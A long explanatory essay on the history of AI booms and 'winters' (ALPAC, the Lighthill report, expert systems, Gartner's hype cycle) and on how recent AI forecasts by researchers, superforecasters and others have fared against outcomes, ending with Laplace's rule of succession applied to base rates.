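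The committee cited an experiment in which people read Russian scientific papers in different translations. In physics, readers of unedited machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editors could improve the output, but that removed the saving, as the Air Force's machine-aided service cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33. There was also no shortage of translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

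ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee was right that good general translation was a long way off, but it unfairly compared the output of 1964 with sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which read better. Hutchins points out that programmers had built the 1954 system to handle a small set of sentences, while the later systems had to translate unprepared text.

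According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. But projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, before the committee reported. Two others continued until 1972 and 1975. The committee seems to have hastened a decline that had already begun. It also recommended funding computer research on language as a science, whether or not the research helped translators.

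### The Lighthill report and US defence money

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, who did not work on AI, to survey the field. He spent about two months on it. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found respectable progress in automating specific tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was much harsher about attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots, and he doubted that AI was a coherent field.

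He blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities that Dreyfus had described in chess. Programs succeeded only when their designers supplied a lot of detailed human knowledge about a narrow problem. One of his examples was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. DENDRAL was an early expert system, so he had praised the method behind the next boom in the report most often blamed for the first winter.

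Lighthill also compared past forecasts with results. In 1972 respected scientists were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He was right to doubt them. But he also thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

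The Lighthill report is weaker evidence of general disappointment with AI than it seems, because the Science Research Council had its own reasons for wanting criticism. Researchers were asking for expensive American computers, and Donald Michie's department at Edinburgh was full of disputes. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses archives to show that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, reports that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. The government returned to the field in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which had about £350 million over five years for computing research, including AI.

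In the United States, most of the money came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), whose early grants had few conditions. *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) gives the example of Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. Year-by-year AI funding for the period is hard to estimate reliably because so much of it was part of larger programmes like this one.

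In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work without a direct military purpose, mainly because of concern during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities. Disappointment with AI contributed to the pressure on some projects, but the law would have affected the laboratories even if their research had gone well.

### Was there a first winter?

The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. He counted members of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the ACM, the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew about 23% a year during the supposed depths of the winter, slightly faster than from 1969 to 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and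 1978.

Haigh also found that use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books stopped growing in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, but rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. In a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson goes further and calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up even while basic research struggled.

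Society membership is a poor measure of funding, since joining costs little and a student can join while a laboratory is losing its grants. Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories that depended on DARPA may have suffered. Their members wrote most of the memoirs, which may explain why people remember a general winter. The evidence better fits separate cuts to machine translation in the United States, to basic AI research in Britain, and to neural networks after Minsky and Papert criticized them in a 1969 book.

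Two of these cuts hit methods or goals that later succeeded. Neural networks now underlie machine translation and most other AI. A fall in funding shows that sponsors lost confidence, but research that they correctly expect to yield little in the next ten years may still succeed within fifty.

### Expert systems and R1

The boom of the 1980s is much less disputed. It began with expert systems. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote down the expert's reasoning as rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had produced it and asked the expert what to change.

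The most famous of these programs was R1, also called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's order for a DEC computer into a complete list of compatible parts. The first version used 480 rules. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use, which it estimated saved $10 million a year, and another 500 in development.

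These figures suggest why R1 was a misleading example. DuPont's systems saved an average of $100,000 each, 1/400 of what DEC reported for R1. Expert systems also needed specialists to maintain them. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, reports that DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems by 1989. If each cost $100,000 a year, together they cost about $6 million a year, which DEC could easily justify. At the same salary, the savings from DuPont's average system would have covered one specialist.

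### What the 1980s boom promised

Muehlhauser concludes that this boom was mainly about narrow programs with commercial uses rather than human-level AI. His evidence includes the scarcity of dated predictions and press coverage that was more careful than its headlines suggest. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Two years later the same writer reported that Minsky and another leading researcher, Roger Schank, thought the new systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques on cheaper computers.

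This is convincing for the companies that bought expert systems, but less so for the governments that also funded AI. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government invested heavily. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme, which spent an extra $1 billion over ten years "to achieve machine intelligence" (Roland, 2002, *Strategic Computing*).

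A third project, Cyc, tried to give a computer common sense. Its leader, Doug Lenat, estimated that people would need about 2,000 years of combined work to write down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge. He expected the program would then learn the rest by reading.

Some of the promises were specific enough to score:

| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fifth Generation: 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second | Prototypes reached roughly the lower end by 1992 |
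| Fifth Generation: translation with 100,000 words and 90% accuracy | Not achieved by 1992 |
| Strategic Computing: ten billion instructions a second | Exceeded by 1993 |
| Strategic Computing: machines that see, hear, speak and think like people | Not achieved by 1993 |
| Strategic Computing: a self-driving military vehicle | DARPA dropped the project in 1987 |
| Cyc: learning by reading once it had enough facts | Did not happen as planned |

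Both government programmes did well on computing speed but badly on intelligence. In June 1993 a computer from Thinking Machines, a company DARPA had supported, performed about 60 billion arithmetic operations a second in a standard test. The planners had assumed that existing methods for reasoning, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers were fast enough. Computers became as fast as they expected, but the methods still did not work on that scale. The forecasts for 2000 that Albright studied were also most accurate about computing.

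The programmes had some successes. Speech recognition progressed well, and Carnegie Mellon's work on vehicles helped later researchers. But in June 1992 *The New York Times* reported that the Fifth Generation, on which Japan had spent more than $400 million, had missed many of its goals and that Japanese computer companies did not want the technology.

Market forecasts for expert systems are harder to score, partly because it is unclear what belonged in the market. The textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes says the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. That total includes robots, vision systems and specialised computers as well as expert systems, so a forecast could look right or wrong depending on which of these it counted. The market's direction is clearer, since in July 1990 *The Wall Street Journal* described a bright outlook that had given way to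 slow growth and big cutbacks.

### The warning of 1984 and the fall

AI researchers used the phrase "AI winter" as a warning before the downturn came. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale University introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". He described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. He outlined a worst case for the next five years, which he said some people called the "AI Winter". The name came from the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

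In his scenario, Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, and Japan's government would immediately abandon computing. Every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to keep their grants. According to Communications of the ACM, events at the end of the decade matched this scenario.

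McDermott's scenario partly came true. DARPA did give up on its vehicle and moved its money towards high-performance computing, and much research continued under names such as "machine learning". But Japan completed its ten-year project and began another computing programme, and some start-ups survived. McDermott had also called the scenario unlikely, so he deserves credit for seeing the danger but not for predicting the outcome.

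The market for Lisp machines shrank especially fast. These were expensive computers with processors designed for Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Symbolics, the largest maker, had annual sales of more than $100 million in the mid-1980s. But ordinary workstations improved quickly, and by 1987 many customers could run Lisp well enough on these cheaper machines. Lisp Machines, Inc., a rival, went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. Both companies would probably have lost most of their market even if expert systems had met every expectation.

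According to Communications of the ACM, the companies that sold expert-system software had a different problem, because most buyers could not find or afford the staff to run it. The magazine compares them with companies that sold relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both technologies came out of research laboratories at about the same time, and start-ups sold both. Databases became standard equipment in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. The comparison is evidence against any rule that a new technology must go through a collapse.

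Many expert systems stayed in use after the industry collapsed. The computer scientist Jaime Carbonell told Congress that they became part of manufacturing and work planning, and stopped being a subject of academic research. Counting mentions of AI can therefore exaggerate the winter. By 2010, references to AI in English-language books had fallen by more than two-thirds from their peak, but a factory could still be using rules from the 1980s without anybody calling them AI. South Korea avoided the decline, and its AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

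### Gartner's hype cycle

Many people see these events as examples of a general pattern. The consultancy Gartner introduced its hype cycle in 1995 to help companies decide when to buy a new technology. It has five stages:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A breakthrough or demonstration attracts attention, though there may be no usable product.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** A few successes get wide publicity, and many companies invest.
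3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Products disappoint, interest falls and some suppliers fail.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Users learn what the technology is good for, and suppliers improve it.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream adoption takes off.

The hype cycle curve combines an early rise and fall in expectations with the slower maturing of the technology, which produces the later climb. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgment, without measuring expectations or maturity directly, and also estimate how many years it will take to reach the plateau.

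Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert tested the model in a 2016 review, *The hype cycle model*, by looking for complete cycles in Gartner's records. They found inconsistencies in how technologies moved through the stages and suggested studying peaks and disappointments without assuming every technology follows this curve.

The investor Michael Mullany tracked technologies across Gartner's yearly charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, followed anything close to the expected path. *The Economist* estimated in a similar analysis in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle. Many others came into wide use without a collapse. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never recovered.

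These figures depend on which technologies Gartner charts and what it calls them. A technology can leave the main chart because it failed, because it became ordinary or because an analyst renamed it, so one fifth is a rough estimate. Even if the true share were twice as high, most technologies would still not follow the curve.

AI's history fits the hype cycle model only loosely. The model describes one technology that disappoints people and then matures. Expert systems had a clear peak and trough, but public interest in them never recovered. AI became popular again in the 2010s because of neural networks, a different technology that had been outside the mainstream of the field during the earlier boom.

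### Investment in 2025 and 2026

Gartner placed generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023 and just past it in 2024. In its 2025 AI chart, generative AI was in the trough and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, were at the peak.

Investment kept rising as Gartner's assessment fell. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to a 2026 report by Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, which *Fortune* reported in October 2026, total as much as $740 billion. Not all of this is for AI, but the spending is far larger than anything in the 1980s. Strategic Computing's extra $1 billion over ten years would be roughly $2.7 billion in today's money. The four companies spent that much in less than three days in 2025.

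The railway and internet booms are closer comparisons. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes how American railway companies borrowed heavily to build lines until they could not sell all their bonds. Many went bankrupt, and a financial panic followed in 1873. In late 2025, American share prices relative to long-run earnings were close to their dot-com peak.

EconoFact outlines several ways an AI boom could end badly for investors. The technology could raise productivity more slowly than they expect, as happened at first with railways and the internet. It could also work well but earn too little for the companies that built it, because competition drives prices down. In that case, businesses using AI could prosper while its suppliers went bankrupt. A milder possibility is a shakeout, in which the boom continues but a few companies win and many others fail.

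A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence of what the machines can do. People kept using railways after the 1873 crash and the internet after the 2000 crash. Heavy investment is likewise only evidence of what investors expect, and the sponsors of AI in the 1980s were confident too.

A downturn would also spread differently now. In the 1960s and 1970s, a few officials could stop most of the work in a field, as the agencies funding machine translation nearly did. Today the money comes mainly from large companies and financial markets, so one critical report could not cut it off. But investors can panic, and companies that have borrowed to build data centres may have to cut back quickly.

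### Do AI winters come on a schedule?

AI has had one, two or three downturns, depending partly on whether machine translation counts separately. They have too little in common to suggest a regular cycle. ALPAC compared poor machine translation with cheap human translators, American military funding changed partly because of a war, and Lisp machines lost to cheaper computers.

The dates do not suggest a regular cycle either. If the winters began in 1973 and 1987, a fourteen-year cycle would have brought another in 2001, when by Haigh's account the field was still in the last one. If the first winter is dated from ALPAC instead, the gap is 21 years and the next winter would have begun in 2008, a few years before the next boom. Booms have also varied in length. The expert systems boom lasted about seven years, from 1980 to 1987, and the present one has already lasted roughly twice as long.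 Sponsors have lost patience with AI before and could do so again, but there are too few cases to predict when.

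## Forecasts about AI made since 2016 that can already be checked

Since 2016 several groups have avoided the main problems with older predictions about AI by asking many people the same questions, recording the answers as dates or probabilities, and setting rules for deciding each question. The evidence so far is lopsided, because an early success can already show that a 2016 forecast for 2050 was too cautious, but no one can show that it was too bold until 2050 has passed.

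### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 answered, about a fifth of those contacted. They gave 20 milestones at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

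Levermore (2023) scored the survey after six and a half years. He judged that ten milestones had happened, compared with the roughly nine the researchers had expected, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). The score would have been about 0.27 if the researchers had put every date 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had brought every date closer by the same factor.

This score is less impressive than it looks, because someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. They would, however, have had to know in advance that roughly a third would happen. Levermore's method was also somewhat unfair to the researchers, because he rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, he counted it as 10%.

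The blogger Scott Alexander graded the same list a few months later in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and counted six milestones that the researchers had put too early and six too late. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which he thought was exactly right. In February of that year, Levermore had marked the same milestone as not yet met, so even these forecasts leave some room for judgement.

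Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. About 740 researchers responded, and their forecasts were much less accurate than those in the first survey. By the time Alexander graded them, nine of the milestones had happened, all earlier than the respondents expected. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program beat poker champions in 2019, but the respondents expected this in 2027.

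Respondents expected five of the milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey. When a question was about something AI could already do, respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood it, but that would not explain their answers on these five.

Alexander suspects that many researchers had no real model of when the milestones would be reached and gave a number of years that sounded right for the difficulty of each problem. The typical milestone date moved back by three years between the two surveys, which were six years apart. People who always say "about six years" for a medium-hard problem will look prescient if it is solved six years later, but foolish if it is solved in three months.

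*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the people who had also been surveyed in 2016. Their combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, shortly before language models began to improve quickly.

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their forecast date for human-level AI had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Of 39 tasks, they expected solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to take the longest, at 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, took three years. Levent Alpöge guided that proof, but an OpenAI model had already settled a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI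 has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

The 2016 respondents had made a similar mistake. They expected machines to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, but this happened in 2026. The actual time was about 0.2 times the predicted time for those theorems and 0.1 times for the Millennium problem, compared with 2 to 22 times for the predictions of the 1950s and 1960s with a clear outcome. The 2016 survey's record now looks less balanced than Alexander found it, because it was then too early to see errors in the forecasts for the most distant milestones.

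In October 2026 Terence Tao, widely considered the best mathematician alive, suggested that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The proof appeared the following month, far sooner than he had suggested.

The surveys' dates for human-level AI deserve less weight than their milestones, because the dates depend so much on how the question is worded. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead. Nobody has a good explanation for a gap of about 70 years between answers to such similar questions. Respondents also named occupations they thought would be among the last to be automatable, most often in computing and mathematics.

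### Forecasting tournaments

Several organisations have put similar questions to trained forecasters, because AI researchers usually lack that training. They include superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted AI scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the results. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best model scored about 7% when the benchmark appeared. The superforecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model by then scored 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%.

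Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, but his forecasts for 2023 were close to the results on both benchmarks. The superforecasters again guessed too low in the second year, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

A larger set of questions ran on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a record. Open Philanthropy commissioned the 111 questions in 2019, with prize money, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at where each true value fell within the range of outcomes that forecasters had considered possible. Over all the questions together, the true value fell in the top tenth of that range about as often as in the bottom tenth, as would be expected if forecasters had no bias.

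But this balance hid opposite errors, as the forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the share prices of technology companies, though that could be chance. Their average score was 0.70, on a scale where zero means doing no better than treating every value in the range as equally likely. The average for all such questions on the site was 2.17, so they did unusually badly on AI.

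The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. Only 38 of its 172 questions have been decided so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
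|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups clearly expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters, but the averages look slightly worse than they are. If the first three rows give the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, an unbiased forecaster would average 50% on them, not 100%. The four results are also closely related, because they all reflect the same improvement in language models.

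Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so it gives little guidance about whom to trust on the next few decades.

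### Forecasts of progress in 2025

By the end of 2024 forecasters had seen several years of fast progress, and their benchmark forecasts became much better. The website AI Digest asked its readers and followers what would happen in 2025, and 421 people answered. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better than people by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the public. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

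| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (problems from security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
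| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters' task was somewhat easier because a new OpenAI model raised several scores while the survey was open. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% to 24%.

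Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Actual revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. It grew 4.8-fold, well past the $19.2 billion that tripling would have produced.

The same people also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The forecasts' Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time would have scored, though three questions are too few to prove much.

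"AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is harder to score. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research during 2027. The group's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The group had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model had reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its market value was months behind.

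The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown roughly as expected. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace rises to 75% and the median to 84%.

In August 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that progress had sped up. The scenario's largest error was about how much the public would worry about AI, and its section on China was mostly wrong. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, but there was no sign of this.

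Three months later the error had changed direction. By one estimate, the forecasters, whom critics had accused of exaggeration, had been too cautious about how much AI would speed up AI research. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the effect of AI on AI research five months ahead of their original scenario. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

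Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* suggested AI revenue at a yearly rate of about $100 billion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* gives about $60 billion as the most generous count from spring 2026, so Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about revenue, unlike the 421 forecasters, who were too pessimistic. The yearly State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The report gave no probabilities for these predictions, so it is hard to tell whether 48% correct is a good result.

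### Radiologists, driverless cars and programmers

Some of the best-known predictions of the period came from individuals, who seldom gave probabilities. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both dates have passed. Programs have matched specialists at some narrow tasks, such as finding particular diseases on a scan, but hospitals have kept hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

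Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and decide which scans to take. Hinton was partly right about what machines would do, but like many earlier forecasters, he wrongly generalized from one task to the whole occupation.

Predictions about driverless cars were too optimistic even about what the cars would be able to do. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. Neither happened. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, expected most of its rides to be in self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week, a tiny share of American taxi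 journeys.

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The 90% forecast was clearly wrong for the software industry as a whole in September 2025, though Amodei said that autumn that it was roughly true inside Anthropic.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much more programmers get done. The AI Futures Project notes that experienced developers in METR's first trial took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A later trial found that AI made developers between 4% and 20% faster, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold in April 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

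In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. US unemployment was a little over 4% in early 2026. The earliest date, May 2026, has passed without anything like what he described, but the prediction remains open until May 2030.

### Workers in exposed occupations

Economists looking for early signs of such losses disagree about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records covering millions of people from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same firms, so that a firm's general troubles would not distort the result. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen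 by about 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline.

Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found a similar result with a different method in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They identified firms that had advertised for people to introduce generative AI, and used online career profiles to compare them with other firms. Within a year and a half, junior employment at the adopting firms fell by about 8% relative to the others, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. But firms that adopt AI early may differ from other firms in ways besides their use of AI.

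For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects larger than about 1% on either pay or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University found that the mix of occupations across the American workforce was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

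These results can all be true. Suppose one worker in fifty is a young person in a highly exposed occupation. Even if none of those affected found other work, a 13% fall in that group's employment would reduce total employment by only about a quarter of one per cent, which would barely show in national figures.

It is less certain that AI caused the decline among the young. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so they would probably have cut back on beginners anyway. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found the same pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. In an Anthropic study of March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. They did find signs that people aged 22 to 25 were starting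 fewer jobs in exposed occupations, but the result was barely statistically significant.

Forecasters do not expect this to reverse soon. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2026, 2030 and 2040 would have a year's experience or less. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the typical expert expects the share to stay near its current low.

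It is also too early to check most of the other forecasts about jobs, including Frey and Osborne's. The World Economic Forum predicted in 2025 that 92 million jobs would disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million new ones would appear, though it attributed these changes to AI and several other causes. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave only a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2037.

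### Are capabilities predicted too late and effects too early?

Many people draw this lesson from the recent record. It fits the Metaculus tournament, the radiologists and the poll about public concern, but it has important exceptions on both sides. Forecasters expected driverless cars too early. Researchers in the 2016 survey overestimated progress in robotics and game-playing and underestimated progress in language and programming. The largest group of forecasters also put AI revenue far too low, and revenue is the best measure we have of how much people are willing to pay for AI.

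The choice of questions probably explains part of the pattern. Benchmark questions are usually about the best score any model has achieved, which can only rise. People design benchmarks to be hard for current models, and companies then work to improve their scores. The other measures are often only loosely related to AI. Prieto points out that the Metaculus questions on computing power included a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The poll on public concern asks people to name the country's most important problem, so someone very worried about AI could still answer "inflation".

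Some of these forecasts covered the same event, so their errors are not independent. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and the 2022 survey of researchers covered the same jump in language models, so forecasters who failed to foresee it would have been wrong in all three. Benchmark forecasts for 2025, made after that jump, were fairly good. But the mathematical results of 2026 again surprised almost everybody, so the evidence that forecasters expect too little from language models comes from more than one event.

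The evidence that people predict social effects too early is much weaker, especially for jobs. None of the scored sets of forecasts includes a question about employment that has been resolved. The 2022 tournament asked about the share of people in the labour force in rich countries, but the Forecasting Research Institute will not have the answer until 2030. Until then, the evidence is a few famous failed predictions, such as Hinton's.

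## Calculating a base rate from past episodes

No set of forecasts scored against outcomes has yet settled a question about AI and jobs, so people who doubt the current warnings usually appeal to history. They argue that machines did not cause lasting mass unemployment after the alarms of the 1930s, 1960s or 1980s, so AI probably won't either. Turning this argument into a probability requires deciding what to count, and different choices give very different answers.

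### Laplace's rule of succession

If an event has failed to happen four times out of four, its frequency so far is zero. But four cases are far too few to conclude that it can never happen. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a way around this. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each failure then makes high values of *p* less plausible. After *n* failures and no success, the chance of success on the next trial is the average of the values that remain, weighted by how plausible they are:

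$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the frequency of successes. The chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gives 70 years without human-level AI. The table applies the rule to this record and to the alarms about automation:

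| What counts as a failure | Failures | Forecast | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm (1930s, 1960s, 1980s, 2010s) with no lasting mass unemployment | 4 | The next alarm proves right | 1/6, or 17% |
| A year since 1927 with no lasting mass unemployment caused by machines | 99 | It begins within ten years | 10/110, or 9% |
| A decade since 1956 without human-level AI | 7 | It arrives in the next decade | 1/9, or 11% |
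| A year since 1956 without human-level AI | 70 | It arrives within ten years | 10/81, or 12% |

The 1/6 estimate doesn't specify a date, because nobody knows when the next alarm will come or how long to wait before calling it false. It also depends heavily on Laplace's starting assumption, since two of the six cases in the calculation are imaginary. Someone who started by giving each alarm a 10% chance of proving correct instead of 50%, and kept one imaginary success, would get 1/14, or about 7%.

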